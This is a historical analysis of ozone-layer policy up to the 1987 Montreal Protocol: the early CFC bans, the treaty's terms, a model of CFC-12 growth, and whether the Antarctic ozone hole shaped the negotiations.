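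The reply works for human health, but it leaves out the Southern Ocean. The Convention's definition includes ecosystems. Nobody was monitoring UV-B under the hole in the springs before 1987, but the relation between ozone and UV-B is well enough established to show that UV-B must have risen. If the hole slowed the growth of plankton in 1990, it probably did so in 1985 too. The definition also includes changes in climate, and scientists have since linked Antarctic ozone loss to a southward shift of the summer jet stream and to changes in rainfall across the southern hemisphere. Whether these early effects were large enough to be "significant" is uncertain. But harm as the Convention defines it had probably begun before governments signed the Protocol, although nobody had yet observed it.

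| What counts as harm | What scientists had observed by 16 September 1987 | Did the Protocol come before observed harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Active chlorine in the stratosphere | High levels above McMurdo in 1986 | No |
| Loss of ozone | Severe loss over Antarctica; no accepted loss over the middle latitudes | No for Antarctica, yes for the middle latitudes |
| More UV-B at the ground | An apparent decrease in the United States; no monitoring network in Antarctica | Yes |
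| Damage to living things | Damage from UV-B in experiments, but none traced to ozone loss outdoors | Yes |
| Illness and death | No case traced to ozone loss | Yes |

Benedick's claim is true if harm means disease, but by that definition governments deserve little credit for acting quickly. A treaty signed in 1995 would also have come before anyone had traced a skin cancer to ozone loss, even though eight more years of uncontrolled emissions would have made more cancers unavoidable.

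## What governments had done by September 1987

The amount of illness caused by ozone loss would depend on how much chlorine reached the stratosphere, and therefore on what governments had restricted and when. By the signing in Montreal, several countries had banned CFCs from most spray cans, and the European Community had capped its CFC production capacity. The Vienna Convention had provided for research and talks, and under the Protocol governments promised to halve CFC production and consumption by the end of the 1990s.

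### The American spray-can ban

Spray cans were the easiest place for governments to start cutting CFCs. Their propellant escapes into the air soon after purchase, and manufacturers could already use other gases or mechanical pumps instead. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's regulation *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993), sprays accounted for more than half of American CFC consumption in the mid-1970s.

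In March 1978 the EPA, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned CFC propellants for all uses they considered nonessential. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) lists the ban's three steps. Chemical companies had to stop making CFCs for most sprays on 15 October 1978, and factories had to stop filling cans with them on 15 December. From 15 April 1979 nobody could ship the remaining stock between states, though shops could sell what they had. The agencies exempted some inhalers, contraceptive foams, insecticides, and sprays for aircraft maintenance and electrical cleaning. The ban did not cover refrigerators, air conditioners, foams or solvents, which the agencies planned to decide about later.

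The FDA explained its reasons in its final rule, which is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Stratospheric Ozone I (4 of 8)* (2024), a folder of White House papers. It relied on the National Academy of Sciences and a newer NASA assessment, which predicted that ozone would eventually fall by 10.8% to 16.5% if emissions continued at the 1975 rate. The predicted loss was about twice the Academy's 1976 estimate. The FDA had no measurement of ozone loss, and several commenters on its proposal objected to this. They asked it to wait up to three years for evidence of a decline, and argued that trend analysis would reveal one early enough to limit it.

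The American Chemical Society complained that no earlier regulation had rested on an "unverified scientific projection", and called this a very dangerous precedent. The FDA replied that under the law it "need not wait for actual injury to occur before acting". It also promised to suspend or withdraw the rule if research showed that CFCs were harmless.

The FDA was right not to rely on monitoring, because the ozone loss over Antarctica went unrecognised for so long. A government that waited for a measured decline would not have acted before 1984.

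The ban also cost little, so it was a weak test of a government's foresight. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC 1977) reported an EPA estimate that the aerosol industry might lose $169 million to $267 million a year for four years. Consumers might save $58 million to $240 million a year, because sprays without CFCs usually cost less. Morris's *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle* quotes the head of the FDA weighing "negligible benefit" against "possible catastrophic risk". Few other uses of CFCs had so little to justify them. In 1976, the year Morris gives for the ban, the FDA only announced that it intended to regulate.

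American consumers had begun to boycott CFC sprays in 1975, and manufacturers were already switching away from them. According to the EPA's 1978 announcement, emissions from American sprays fell from 511 million pounds (roughly 232,000 tonnes) in 1973 to about 300 million pounds (roughly 136,000 tonnes) in 1977. Emissions had therefore fallen by about two fifths before the ban began, though some of this fall was probably due to the ban, since companies expected it.

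The United States adopted the ban on the basis of a theory, and the EPA later credited it with cutting CFC use in American sprays by about 95%. If that figure applies to the spray use remaining in 1977, the ban removed about 130,000 tonnes a year. This was around a sixth of world emissions of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1972, which Molina and Rowland had estimated at about 0.8 million tonnes. The whole decline in American sprays from 1973 removed over a quarter of that total.

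### Sweden, Canada, Norway and the European Community

Sweden's ban on CFC sprays took effect on 30 June 1979. Canada negotiated a voluntary reduction, then banned CFCs from hair sprays, deodorants and antiperspirants in 1980. Norway followed with a ban in 1981. All three governments acted on the same forecasts as the Americans, and none had evidence of actual ozone loss. These countries' markets were small, so the bans had little effect on world emissions. The bans mattered more in diplomacy, because the three countries could ask others to adopt measures they had already adopted themselves.

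The European Community did less. According to PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, the Community's policy began with a resolution of May 1978, in which ministers called on member states to prevent any increase in capacity for making CFC-11 and CFC-12. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 26 March 1980 concerning chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1980) made this binding on the nine member states. It also required industry to cut its use of the two gases in spray cans by at least 30% from 1976 levels by the end of 1981. The decision came a few months after the Academy published its highest estimate of ozone loss.

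The Community's cap applied to production capacity rather than actual output. UNEP's *A Review of Government Responses to Governing Council Decision 8/7B and 9/13B* (1982) gives the capacity of the Community's ten producers as 480,000 tonnes a year. They were producing well below that level, so they could have increased output considerably without breaking the rule.

The spray-can target was not demanding either. By the time of UNEP's review, the Community had cut its use of CFCs in spray cans by about 35%. Switzerland, which was not a member and had no law requiring a cut, reduced its own use by 35.1% between 1977 and 1980 through voluntary agreements with industry. Denmark's use was already 48% below its 1976 level in 1979, the year before the Community's decision. The decision probably did more to confirm an existing decline than to cause one.

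In November 1982 the Council of the European Communities adopted a second decision, the *Council Decision of 15 November 1982 on the consolidation of precautionary measures* (1982). A proposal for it, held by UNEP, was to keep the cap, define capacity more exactly, and prevent spray-can use from rising above its 1981 level. The Community later judged the two decisions to be "of limited effect" in the preamble to a regulation available on EUR-Lex, its legal database.

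### How other uses grew

According to figures in UNEP's review, Denmark sharply cut its use of CFCs in sprays but reduced its total use only a little. Denmark made no CFCs, so the table gives the tonnes its industries used.

| Use | 1976 | 1978 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprays | 1,824 | 1,282 | 952 |
| Foam | 1,880 | 1,726 | 2,134 |
| Cooling | 969 | 912 | 1,142 |
| Solvents | 39 | 99 | 111 |
| Other | 47 | 46 | 58 |
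| Total | 4,759 | 4,065 | 4,397 |

Between 1976 and 1979, use in sprays fell by 872 tonnes and all other use rose by 510 tonnes, offsetting nearly three fifths of the reduction. In 1979 total use was rising again, although use in sprays was still declining.

The same thing happened in the United States on a larger scale. The ban removed nearly half of American consumption, but the EPA found that by 1985 the country was using more CFCs than before 1974, so the uses the ban did not cover must have roughly doubled. Air conditioning spread, builders used more insulating foam, and electronics factories washed more circuit boards with CFC-113, a solvent that neither the propellant bans nor the European cap restrained much.

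The chemical industry's reported world production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell by about a quarter between 1974 and 1982, but by 1987 it was back near its peak. The measures of the 1970s had held production below its earlier level for more than a decade, and it would presumably have grown much more without them. But restricting one use could not keep the total down for long while other uses could grow. Refrigerators and rigid foams also hold CFCs for years, so some of the CFCs made in the 1980s would reach the air only later.

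### What the Vienna Convention required

In April 1980 UNEP's Governing Council, which is made up of governments, issued a non-binding recommendation that countries with high use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 reduce it significantly and that no country increase production capacity. A year later the Council decided to begin work on a framework convention, and legal and technical experts first met in Stockholm in January 1982. Some governments still did not understand the problem. According to UNEP, several replied to its inquiries that they did not use CFCs and that "their ozone layer" was therefore not in danger.

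The Vienna Convention of March 1985 required its parties to cooperate in observing the ozone layer and studying the causes and effects of changes to it. They also had to exchange scientific, technical, commercial and legal information and report on what they had done. The convention mentions CFCs only in an annex, among the substances to be studied.

The Convention required parties to adopt "appropriate" laws or policies if activities under their control were found to have, or be likely to have, adverse effects through the ozone layer. They had to do this only within their means and capabilities, and the Convention set no quantity or date for judging whether they had complied. When President Reagan sent it to the Senate in September 1985, he described it as mainly a matter of research and information, according to the message in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library. He added that it could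 serve as a framework for regulations that governments might later consider necessary.

Some governments had wanted to attach regulations to the Vienna Convention at once. The Toronto Group, which included the United States, Canada, the Nordic countries and Switzerland, proposed a protocol ending non-essential uses of CFCs in sprays. The European Community proposed a cap on production capacity and a 30% cut in CFC use in sprays. Each side proposed roughly what it had already done at home, and each plan would have put most of the cost on the other side.

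Each side had a good objection to the other's plan. The Europeans pointed out that a ban on sprays would not stop growth in other uses, as was then happening in the United States. The Toronto Group replied that the European cap would let producers with idle factories expand, while countries without spare capacity could not. Japan and the Soviet Union also opposed strict controls. Nobody had a strong reason to give way based on the scientific forecasts, because the Academy had published its lowest estimate only a year before.

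The conference adopted the Convention without controls, but it also passed a resolution on CFCs. It asked UNEP to organise workshops on CFC production and ways to control it, and then to reopen negotiations, aiming to adopt a protocol in 1987 if possible. It also urged states to limit their emissions in the meantime. The workshops took place in 1986 and the negotiations began that December. The diplomats had set the timetable that led to Montreal before the British paper on the ozone hole appeared, though the timetable did not guarantee an agreement.

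### The terms of 1987

The Protocol covered CFCs 11, 12, 113, 114 and 115 and halons 1211, 1301 and 2402. It set every limit relative to a country's 1986 production and consumption. EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) summarises the limits as a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998 and a halon freeze in 1992. The full timetable for industrialised countries was as follows:

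| From | CFCs | Halons |
|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | Frozen at the 1986 level | No limit |
| January 1992 | Still frozen | Frozen at the 1986 level |
| July 1993 | 20% below 1986 | Still frozen |
| July 1998 | 50% below 1986 | Still frozen |

The second cut would take effect automatically unless two thirds of the parties voting, together accounting for at least two thirds of consumption, chose to stop it.

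The Protocol limits both production and consumption because the Americans and Europeans had each wanted only one of the two. Robert Reinstein, who negotiated this part for the United States, explained the dispute in an oral history published by ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections. The Europeans exported about 40% of the CFCs they made. If the treaty had limited only production, they could have supplied their own customers by exporting less, and countries that depended on imports would have borne the shortage. Limiting consumption too meant that European users also had to cut back.

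A country's production could exceed the limit by 10% of its 1986 level, rising to 15% after July 1998, but only to supply developing countries or to let companies concentrate production in fewer factories. Reinstein said a chemical plant runs badly below about 70% of capacity, so closing one of two plants is cheaper than running both at half capacity. The Community could meet the consumption limits as a group. Another clause allowed the Soviet Union to finish factories it had already planned and begun to build.

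Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person each year could delay every limit by ten years and increase consumption up to that level in the meantime. China and India together had nearly 1.9 billion people, so at 0.3 kilograms each they could in principle have reached more than 500,000 tonnes a year, enough to offset much of the industrialised countries' cuts. Neither had signed, and both used far less than 0.3 kilograms per person in 1987.

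The trade rules discouraged countries from staying outside the treaty. Parties had to stop importing the controlled substances from non-parties within a year of the Protocol's entry into force. They would then draw up a list of products containing the substances, such as refrigerators, and restrict imports of those too. Finally, they would study whether they could restrict products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics. Reinstein said the rules were meant for countries like South Korea, which could otherwise have undercut foreign manufacturers by using the cheaper old chemicals. A non-party was exempt if it could show that it was obeying the limits.

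The Protocol could enter into force only after ratification by at least 11 states that together represented two thirds of world consumption. From 1990, the parties had to review the controls at least every four years, using the latest scientific, environmental, technical and economic evidence.

In the protocol's preamble, governments declared the "ultimate objective" of eliminating emissions of ozone-depleting substances, as scientific knowledge developed and with regard to technical and economic considerations. The preamble also referred to "precautionary measures", which UNEP's Governing Council had already called for on CFCs in April 1980. The European Community used the same phrase in the title of its 1982 decision. The wording therefore dated from when governments had only the theory, and negotiators could keep it whether or not the ozone hole had changed their minds.

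The Protocol's list of substances omitted carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, two industrial solvents that UNEP's scientific committee had warned about in 1980. The committee estimated that chlorine compounds other than CFC-11 and CFC-12 would add about a third to the eventual ozone loss if emissions stayed the same, and methyl chloroform emissions were growing fast. The list also omitted HCFCs, close relatives of CFCs that do less damage to ozone and that chemical companies planned to sell as substitutes. Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, calls the agreement a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution, and argues that later changes made it effective.

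### What halving emissions does to CFC-12

A simple calculation shows how far a 50% cut would have gone. CFC-12 mixes so thoroughly that one can treat the whole atmosphere as a single box, with emissions flowing in and sunlight destroying a fixed fraction of the gas each year:

dB/dt = E − B/τ

B is the amount of CFC-12 in the atmosphere, E is the emissions in a year, and τ is the gas's average lifetime, about 100 years. The last term, B/τ, is the amount destroyed in a year.

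Cox and colleagues gave a CFC-12 concentration of about 400 parts per trillion for late 1985. Two more years of growth bring this to about 430 by September 1987. One part per trillion throughout the atmosphere weighs about 21,000 tonnes, so the atmosphere held about 9 million tonnes of CFC-12. Emissions are less certain because some producing countries did not report their output, but 450,000 tonnes a year is a reasonable round figure for 1987.

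Destroyed each year: 9,000,000 / 100 = 90,000 tonnes

Change with emissions as they were: 450,000 − 90,000 = +360,000 tonnes a year

Change with emissions halved: 225,000 − 90,000 = +135,000 tonnes a year

The first change is about 17 parts per trillion a year, close to what monitoring stations were recording, so the assumed emissions cannot be far wrong. Halving emissions reduces the yearly rise to about 6 parts per trillion, a little over a third of what it was, but the amount of CFC-12 still grows. It stops growing only when emissions equal the amount destroyed:

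E = B/τ = 90,000 tonnes a year

Required cut: 1 − 90,000 / 450,000 = 80%

The level in later years follows from the solution of the equation, where B₀ is the amount at the start:

B(t) = Eτ + (B₀ − Eτ) × e^(−t/τ)

The table assumes that the whole cut happens at once in 1987 and that emissions then stay constant. Concentrations are in parts per trillion.

| Cut in emissions | Change in the first year | Level after 50 years | Eventual level |
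|---|---|---|---|
| None | +17 | 1,100 | 2,140 |
| 50% | +6 | 680 | 1,070 |
| 80% | 0 | 430 | 430 |
| 100% | −4 | 260 | 0 |

With emissions halved, the atmosphere would eventually hold about two and a half times as much CFC-12 as in 1987. Stopping the rise would take a cut of between 71% and 85%, assuming emissions of 400,000 to 500,000 tonnes and a lifetime of 80 to 120 years. CFC-11 breaks down about twice as fast, so stabilising it would take a smaller cut, though still more than 50%.

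The real timetable was slower. If emissions had stayed at 450,000 tonnes a year until July 1993 and then stayed 20% lower for five years, CFC-12 would have reached about 580 parts per trillion by the time the second cut took effect, more than a third above its 1987 level, and would still have been rising afterwards. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that every country follows the timetable and that emissions fall as soon as production does.

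### Were the early controls enough?

The spray-can bans and the European cap were not enough to prevent the Antarctic ozone hole, which opened while they were in force. They probably delayed it, or at least made it less severe, because without them the stratosphere would have held more chlorine by the mid-1980s. Benedick said the hole appeared when chlorine reached about two parts per billion. To keep chlorine below that level, governments would have had to start in the 1970s and also restrict CFCs in refrigeration, foams and solvents.

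If only losses over the middle latitudes count, the test also includes the 1987 limits. The negotiators had some reason to think these limits were adequate. The models in *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* had predicted little loss of total ozone if CFC emissions stayed constant while other gases rose, and the Protocol went further than holding emissions constant. But those models were incomplete, and ozone over the middle latitudes was already declining at the chlorine levels of 1987. The limits allowed chlorine to keep rising, so they could not have prevented a loss that had begun at a lower level.

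Governments did not intend the 50% cut in the 1987 agreement to be final. The preamble named elimination as the ultimate aim, and the agreement provided for regular reviews. This is the best defence of the agreement, but it does not show that the agreement was sufficient, because governments agreed to end CFC production only in 1990, two years after the Ozone Trends Panel had reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere.

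## Whether the ozone hole caused the Montreal agreement

In March 1985 governments could not agree to limit any ozone-depleting substance, but thirty months later they promised to halve their use of CFCs. The British report of the Antarctic ozone hole came out between the two conferences. Benedick denied that the hole changed the governments' minds, and most of the official papers support him. Some historians and social scientists argue that it influenced the delegates in ways the papers did not record.

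### Why the negotiators set the hole aside

Benedick, who called the hole an anomaly in his testimony, wrote in his history of the negotiations that the delegates deliberately ignored it because no accepted theory could explain it. They worked instead from computer forecasts of a slow, worldwide loss of ozone.

The Americans had a practical reason not to rest their case on the Antarctic hole. Scientists were preparing to fly into it, and nobody knew what they would find. If they had found that winds caused the hole, opponents of controls could have claimed that the whole case had collapsed, even though the forecasts of worldwide loss did not depend on the hole. Benedick also said he had insisted that his delegation never exaggerate the science, because the other side could have used any exaggeration against it.

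Parson (2003), in *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, a history based on interviews and archives, similarly found that all the records of the talks, and of the scientific advice delegates received, were consistent with the claim that they did not consider the hole. These records are better evidence than Benedick's memory. But if the delegates had agreed not to discuss the hole, the records would not mention it even if they had it in mind. The records also come from the conference rooms, while governments decided their delegations' instructions at home.

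Robert Reinstein, who joined the negotiations in April 1987 and was Benedick's alternate in Montreal, remembered the talks differently. In his oral history for ADST, he called the discovery of the hole "one of the big events affecting the negotiations" but did not explain how it had affected them. He was speaking many years later and got some details wrong, such as the date of the 50% cut, which he gave as 1992. Benedick also had a stake in the question. The State Department's official documentary history, *Foreign Relations, 1981–1989, Volume XLI*, describes him as a strong advocate of a treaty, and his claim that the Protocol was preventive would be weaker if the hole had prompted it.

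### Plans that came before the discovery

Governments decided to negotiate before the discovery of the ozone hole was published. Burgess argues that they could respond quickly to the discovery only because their Vienna resolution had already authorized UNEP to start talks.

Some American officials tried to keep the United States from signing the Vienna Convention. According to *The Battle of Montreal* (Militello, 2019), Allen Wallis, a senior economic official at the State Department, advised Secretary of State George Shultz against signing because he expected the Convention to lead to international regulation, which would undermine President Reagan's programme of deregulation at home. Business representatives wanted the United States to sign, and it did.

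Militello sees the Protocol as an American attempt to impose on the world a level of protection that the United States already had. American companies had paid to replace CFCs in most sprays, while many foreign competitors had not. In late 1983, mid-level EPA officials argued that the United States should join the Toronto Group because the group's plans were similar to American rules, and the United States joined.

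This explains the American position in 1985 better than the one in 1987. A worldwide ban on CFC sprays would have cost American companies almost nothing. Cutting all uses by half affected refrigeration, foams and solvents, and the United States was still the largest consumer of CFCs. Militello also thinks historians have overestimated how much the British discovery influenced the talks, but he cites Benedick in support, so his opinion is not independent evidence.

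American law gave the government another reason to want a treaty. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA in 1984 to make it regulate the remaining uses of CFCs, and under a settlement the agency had to decide by late 1987 whether to do so. In June 1987 the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet committee, warned Reagan that Congress and the courts might force cuts on American companies alone if the talks failed. It added that such cuts would put American business at a disadvantage abroad without saving the ozone layer. The lawsuit was older than the British paper, so the government would have faced legal pressure even without the hole. But Congress, where the Senate had by June 1987 passed a resolution calling for an automatic cut of 50%, might have pressed less hard.

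### DuPont and its competitors

American industry accepted international controls before the formal talks began. In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 companies that made or used CFCs, announced that it would support such controls. DuPont also changed its position that year and backed international rules to cap the growth of emissions.

DuPont's new position closely followed *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, the 1986 assessment, which attributed the danger mainly to growth in emissions. A company that took the assessment's forecasts seriously would have supported a cap on growth, as DuPont did. Militello thinks the assessment influenced the Alliance too.

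DuPont may also have seen a chance to profit from regulation. Falkner reports that many observers suspected the company of promoting it to create a market for substitutes, in which DuPont expected to lead. DuPont had spent about $70 million on research into substitutes in the late 1970s and resumed that work in 1986, before governments signed the Protocol. Unlike an American law, a treaty would also bind European producers.

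The Alliance made its announcement one month after NASA published its full satellite analysis of the hole, so the timing alone does not rule out a connection. But the European producers also knew about the hole and were not persuaded. The French company Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended. Reinstein said that the European Community was protecting the British company ICI, which did not yet have substitutes. The companies' commercial positions explain their different responses better than the hole does.

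European governments often followed their companies' positions. Benedick told the Senate that executives served on official delegations, and that his team once found a European Community negotiating instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. He also said that the British government, then strongly opposed to controls, stopped funding the Antarctic research that had found the hole, and that American chemical manufacturers replaced the funding. Benedick inferred that the British decision was political. If he was right, the discovery did not at first make Britain more supportive of a treaty.

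### From Geneva to Montreal

In November 1986 the State Department approved an opening position for the talks. The United States would ask for an early freeze on the most dangerous substances, followed by long-term cuts. The position paper gave cuts of 20%, 50% and 90% as examples, with dates to be negotiated. The European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union wanted much less.

The first round opened in Geneva on 1 December, and four environmental groups attended, as did industry representatives. More groups came to the second round, in Vienna in February, and more again to the third, in Geneva in April. Meanwhile, the Community was working out its own position. The British minister William Waldegrave told Parliament that the Community's environment ministers had discussed the subject on 19 March and expected to return to it in May (Hansard (1987)).

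The April round produced most of the eventual agreement. Tolba took an active part, and the chairman's text, dated 30 April, contained a freeze, an automatic cut of 20% and a further cut of 30%. In May, Negroponte told his superiors at the State Department that the round had brought the participating nations "within reach of agreement" (*Ozone Protection Negotiations*, 1987).

The Americans and Europeans still disagreed about whether to limit consumption or production. Reinstein said that he and a friend from the European Commission worked out over dinner that the answer was to limit both. Neither man's instructions allowed him to propose this, so they persuaded a Swedish delegate to do it, and both then promised to take the idea home. The Europeans accepted it fairly easily, but the EPA objected, and Reinstein overcame its objections only during the final session in Montreal.

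The size of the cuts also remained in dispute until late in the talks. Deputy Secretary of State John Whitehead described the split in a mid-July letter published by the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that collects declassified documents. He wrote that Canada, Norway and New Zealand openly backed the American position, while Belgium and Denmark supported it behind the scenes. He also wrote that the European Commission's attitude was encouraging Japan and the Soviet Union to resist significant reductions. More than two years after the British paper on the hole, the main opponents still had not accepted deep cuts.

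### The decision in Washington

The American position nearly changed during the talks. In February 1987 Paul Gigot, a White House fellow on leave from the *Wall Street Journal*, asked in a memo whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified a phase-down of CFCs. He preferred a freeze, and warned that the administration might end up allied with Germany's Green Party. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led the opposition in the cabinet. On 12 May, in the memo *Ozone Layer Protocol Negotiations*, Bledsoe (1987) asked another White House official what the American position should be.

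By then the United States had declared its position abroad. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Discussion at today's Domestic Policy Council Meeting regarding Ozone* (1987) described that position as consistent with the chairman's text, so a retreat would have been obvious to the other delegations. The Domestic Policy Council met on 20 May. Benedick's *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1987) reports that the meeting did not resolve the deep divisions between agencies. Shultz then warned the attorney general that any retreat could reopen the entire negotiation.

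The White House economists supplied an argument that Hodel's side found hard to answer. The EPA's risk assessment had combined forecasts of the ozone layer with estimates of how many people would die from the extra ultraviolet radiation. On 15 May, Moore (1987), in *Ozone Background Paper*, put a value on those skin cancer deaths among Americans then alive or born by 2075 for the Council of Economic Advisers.

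| Measure | Deaths avoided | Benefit in 1987 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze, then an automatic cut of 20% | 992,900 | about $1.3 trillion |
| Further cut of 30% | 78,700 | $106 billion |

In both rows, each death avoided is worth about $1.3 million, after discounting for the years before it would have occurred. Moore called the benefits a lower bound because they left out cataracts, non-fatal cancers and all damage outside human health. He put the ratio of benefits to costs for the freeze and first cut at about 100 to 1, which implies a cost of around $13 billion. Even if the EPA had overestimated the deaths tenfold, the benefits would still have been about ten times the cost. However, he assumed that people would not change their behaviour, for example by spending less time in the sun.

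The further 30% cut added only about 8% to the number of deaths avoided. The forecasts assumed that CFC use would otherwise keep growing, so most of the benefit came from stopping that growth. The economists also thought the further cut worthwhile, but their figures supported it much less strongly than they did the freeze and first cut.

Reagan met the Domestic Policy Council on 18 June. In its talking points for the meeting, *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), the Council of Economic Advisers admitted that it had been "initially skeptical" and compared environmentalists to the boy who cried wolf. It now supported a strong treaty because of the health risks and the relatively small cost of controls.

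The whole cabinet committee supported a freeze. Even Hodel's department would accept a cut of 20% if a majority of the treaty's parties voted for it after a scientific review in 1990. The agencies disagreed most about the further 30%, which would bring the total to half:

| Position on the further 30% cut | Agencies in favour |
|---|---|
| Automatic, unless two thirds of the parties vote to stop it | State Department, EPA |
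| Only if a majority of the parties vote for it | Health and Human Services, Justice, Energy, Defense, Trade Representative, Council on Environmental Quality |
| No further cut scheduled | Commerce, Interior, White House science office |

Reagan chose the automatic cut, as the State Department and the EPA wanted. The National Security Archive calls his reasons something of a mystery. It credits Shultz and the economists, and notes that conservatives in the administration were weak that month because of the Iran-Contra scandal. Some scholars have also wondered whether Reagan's skin cancers, which surgeons removed in 1985 and 1987, influenced him. Benedick thought Hodel's side had damaged itself by claiming that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, a claim that Congress and the press ridiculed.

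Neither the paper setting out Reagan's options nor the economists' talking points mentioned Antarctica. The Domestic Policy Council told Reagan that most scientists expected significant ozone depletion by 2040 unless governments acted. His instructions of 25 June concerned chemicals "believed capable of future depletion" (White House, 1987). Anyone who read only these papers would have thought that CFCs had not yet destroyed a significant amount of ozone.

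In his diary for 18 June, Reagan described CFCs as chemicals "that are destroying the Ozone layer", which suggests he thought the damage had already begun. He may have been writing loosely after a long meeting, or he may have heard about the hole from officials, newspapers or television. A policy paper would not show whether hearing about it influenced him.

### Pictures of the hole

The political scientist Karen Litfin argued that governments' interests in the ozone talks depended on how officials understood the problem. She gave an important role to "knowledge brokers", who translated scientific findings for policymakers, and thought the hole created "a sense of crisis" among them. If she was right, the hole could have influenced the talks even though nobody used it as an argument. For example, a delegate might view a forecast of a 7% loss differently after learning that the same kind of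 model had failed to predict a 40% loss over Antarctica.

Robert Watson of NASA, who chaired the international assessments, told the sociologist Reiner Grundmann in an interview that satellite pictures of the ozone hole had an important effect on the negotiators, especially those from the European Community. The pictures showed that the hole covered a continent and came back each year. Watson was well placed to see the delegates' reactions, but he had shown them the pictures himself and may have overrated the effect.

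The historians Sebastian Grevsmühl and Régis Briday traced how widely the pictures had spread. They searched television and news archives in France, Germany, Switzerland and the United States, and read every issue of the British magazine *New Scientist* from the report of the discovery to the signing. They also used interviews with scientists and negotiators. They found that NASA's maps were available to anyone by late 1985, and that scientists showed them at Senate hearings and in talks to diplomats. *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* printed several in colour.

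Watson had begun using the maps before the formal talks. In October 1985 the American embassy in London invited Farman to meet him and see the latest ones. Farman recalled that events moved much faster after that meeting. One delegate remembered Watson showing pictures of the hole at the beginning of the negotiations in Montreal. Officially the delegates did not use that information, but the same delegate compared it to a remark that a judge strikes from the record after the jury has heard it, because "it's in their brain". Grevsmühl and Briday guess that Watson probably showed animations too, since a NASA scientist had made some by late 1985.

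Television brought the hole to a wider audience. The American science programme *Nova* broadcast "The Hole in the Sky" on 24 February 1987, during the second round of talks, and it aired in Britain on 3 September, just before the final session. In March 1987 a Swiss programme linked the hole to falling ozone over Arosa, a resort where measurements began in 1926. Grevsmühl and Briday argue that such programmes put pressure on governments by worrying the public.

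Their findings suggest that the pressure was modest. The media showed only a few pictures and animations before the signing, and none of *New Scientist*'s ozone articles included one. Other subjects, such as the Chernobyl disaster, received far more attention. The two historians call the effect of the pictures important but admit that nobody can quantify it. They have good evidence that delegates saw the hole, but much less that seeing it changed what any delegation agreed to.

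They also argue that the pictures helped to justify the precautionary principle in the treaty. This is less convincing as an explanation of the principle's origin, because governments had already restricted CFCs as a precaution before the discovery of the hole. The pictures could still have made governments readier to apply it. But not everyone who wanted a strict treaty welcomed the pictures. The *New Scientist* journalist Debora MacKenzie wrote in a review of the *Nova* programme that the hole might have nothing to do with CFCs, and that the worldwide threat already justified a strong agreement.

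The best comparison for judging the hole's effect is a meeting in January 1985, shortly before the hole was discovered. According to Militello, the Americans described a new Harvard University theory that the ozone layer would collapse once chlorine passed a certain level. The Community's negotiators called this alarmist. Four months later the British reported a collapse. It did not happen in the way the Harvard scientists had predicted, but it made the idea of sudden ozone loss much harder to dismiss as alarmist.

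Some people at the time thought the hole had sped up the treaty. Six weeks before the signing, *The Press*, a New Zealand newspaper, reported that scientists' growing concern, particularly since the discovery of the hole, had "hastened" the protocol (*Protocol expected to help save ozone*). New Zealand had more reason than most countries to worry about Antarctica, so its newspapers may have overstated the hole's influence.

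After the signing, American diplomats openly used the hole to support the agreement. A State Department cable told embassies to make sure host governments knew about that year's record ozone loss over Antarctica, and said the preliminary findings confirmed the wisdom of the Protocol. The department evidently thought the hole could persuade governments once uncertainty about its cause no longer threatened the agreement, but this does not show that the hole had persuaded them earlier.

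### If nobody had noticed the hole

Suppose nobody had recognised the ozone hole until after September 1987, because Farman had kept treating the low ozone values as noise and NASA had kept trusting the faulty reading from the South Pole. Everything else stays the same, including the 1974 theory, the Vienna resolution, the 1986 assessment and the lawsuit against the EPA.

Without the discovery of the ozone hole, governments would very probably still have agreed on some binding limits. The Toronto Group and the European Community had both proposed controls at Vienna, before the discovery, though they could not agree on which ones. The 1986 assessment gave them a reason to stop CFC emissions from growing, and DuPont was willing to accept a halt to that growth. Opposition to a strong treaty was fierce in Washington, but every agency on the committee supported a freeze. A treaty that froze production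 and consumption, perhaps with a small cut later, would have satisfied most of these governments and companies.

It is harder to say whether governments would have agreed by 1987 without the ozone hole. They had set that date as a target before the hole was discovered, and the EPA had its own deadline under the settlement. But experts had spent more than three years preparing the Vienna Convention, which set no limits, while governments negotiated the Protocol in nine months. Alarm about the hole could explain the difference, as could the 1986 workshops and the earlier work on the Convention, which gave negotiators a much better start. A treaty in 1987 seems quite possible without the hole, but so does a delay of a year or two.

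The ozone hole could have made the most difference to the size of the cut. According to the economists' figures, governments that relied on the forecasts had a good case for a freeze but only a modest one for a 50% cut. The models' severe failure over Antarctica was an extra reason to cut more deeply, because their forecasts of ozone loss elsewhere might also be too low.

Supporters of a larger cut also had other arguments. The State Department and the EPA said that a 20% cut would give a false sense that governments had done enough. According to Militello, companies could achieve a 20% cut by recycling CFCs and wasting less, but would need substitutes to reach 50%. The larger cut was therefore a way to make companies develop substitutes, and this argument did not depend on the hole.

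The date of the American proposal does not help to separate these motives. The State Department approved its opening position, with cuts of up to 90%, in November 1986, eighteen months after the British paper and a few weeks after Solomon told reporters that chemistry was causing the hole. The officials who wrote the proposal knew about the hole, whether or not it influenced them. Before the discovery, the Toronto Group had asked only for an end to non-essential uses of CFCs in sprays. The group became much more ambitious between 1985 and 1986, when the hole became widely known, but growing use of CFCs in other products and the new assessment could also have caused the change.

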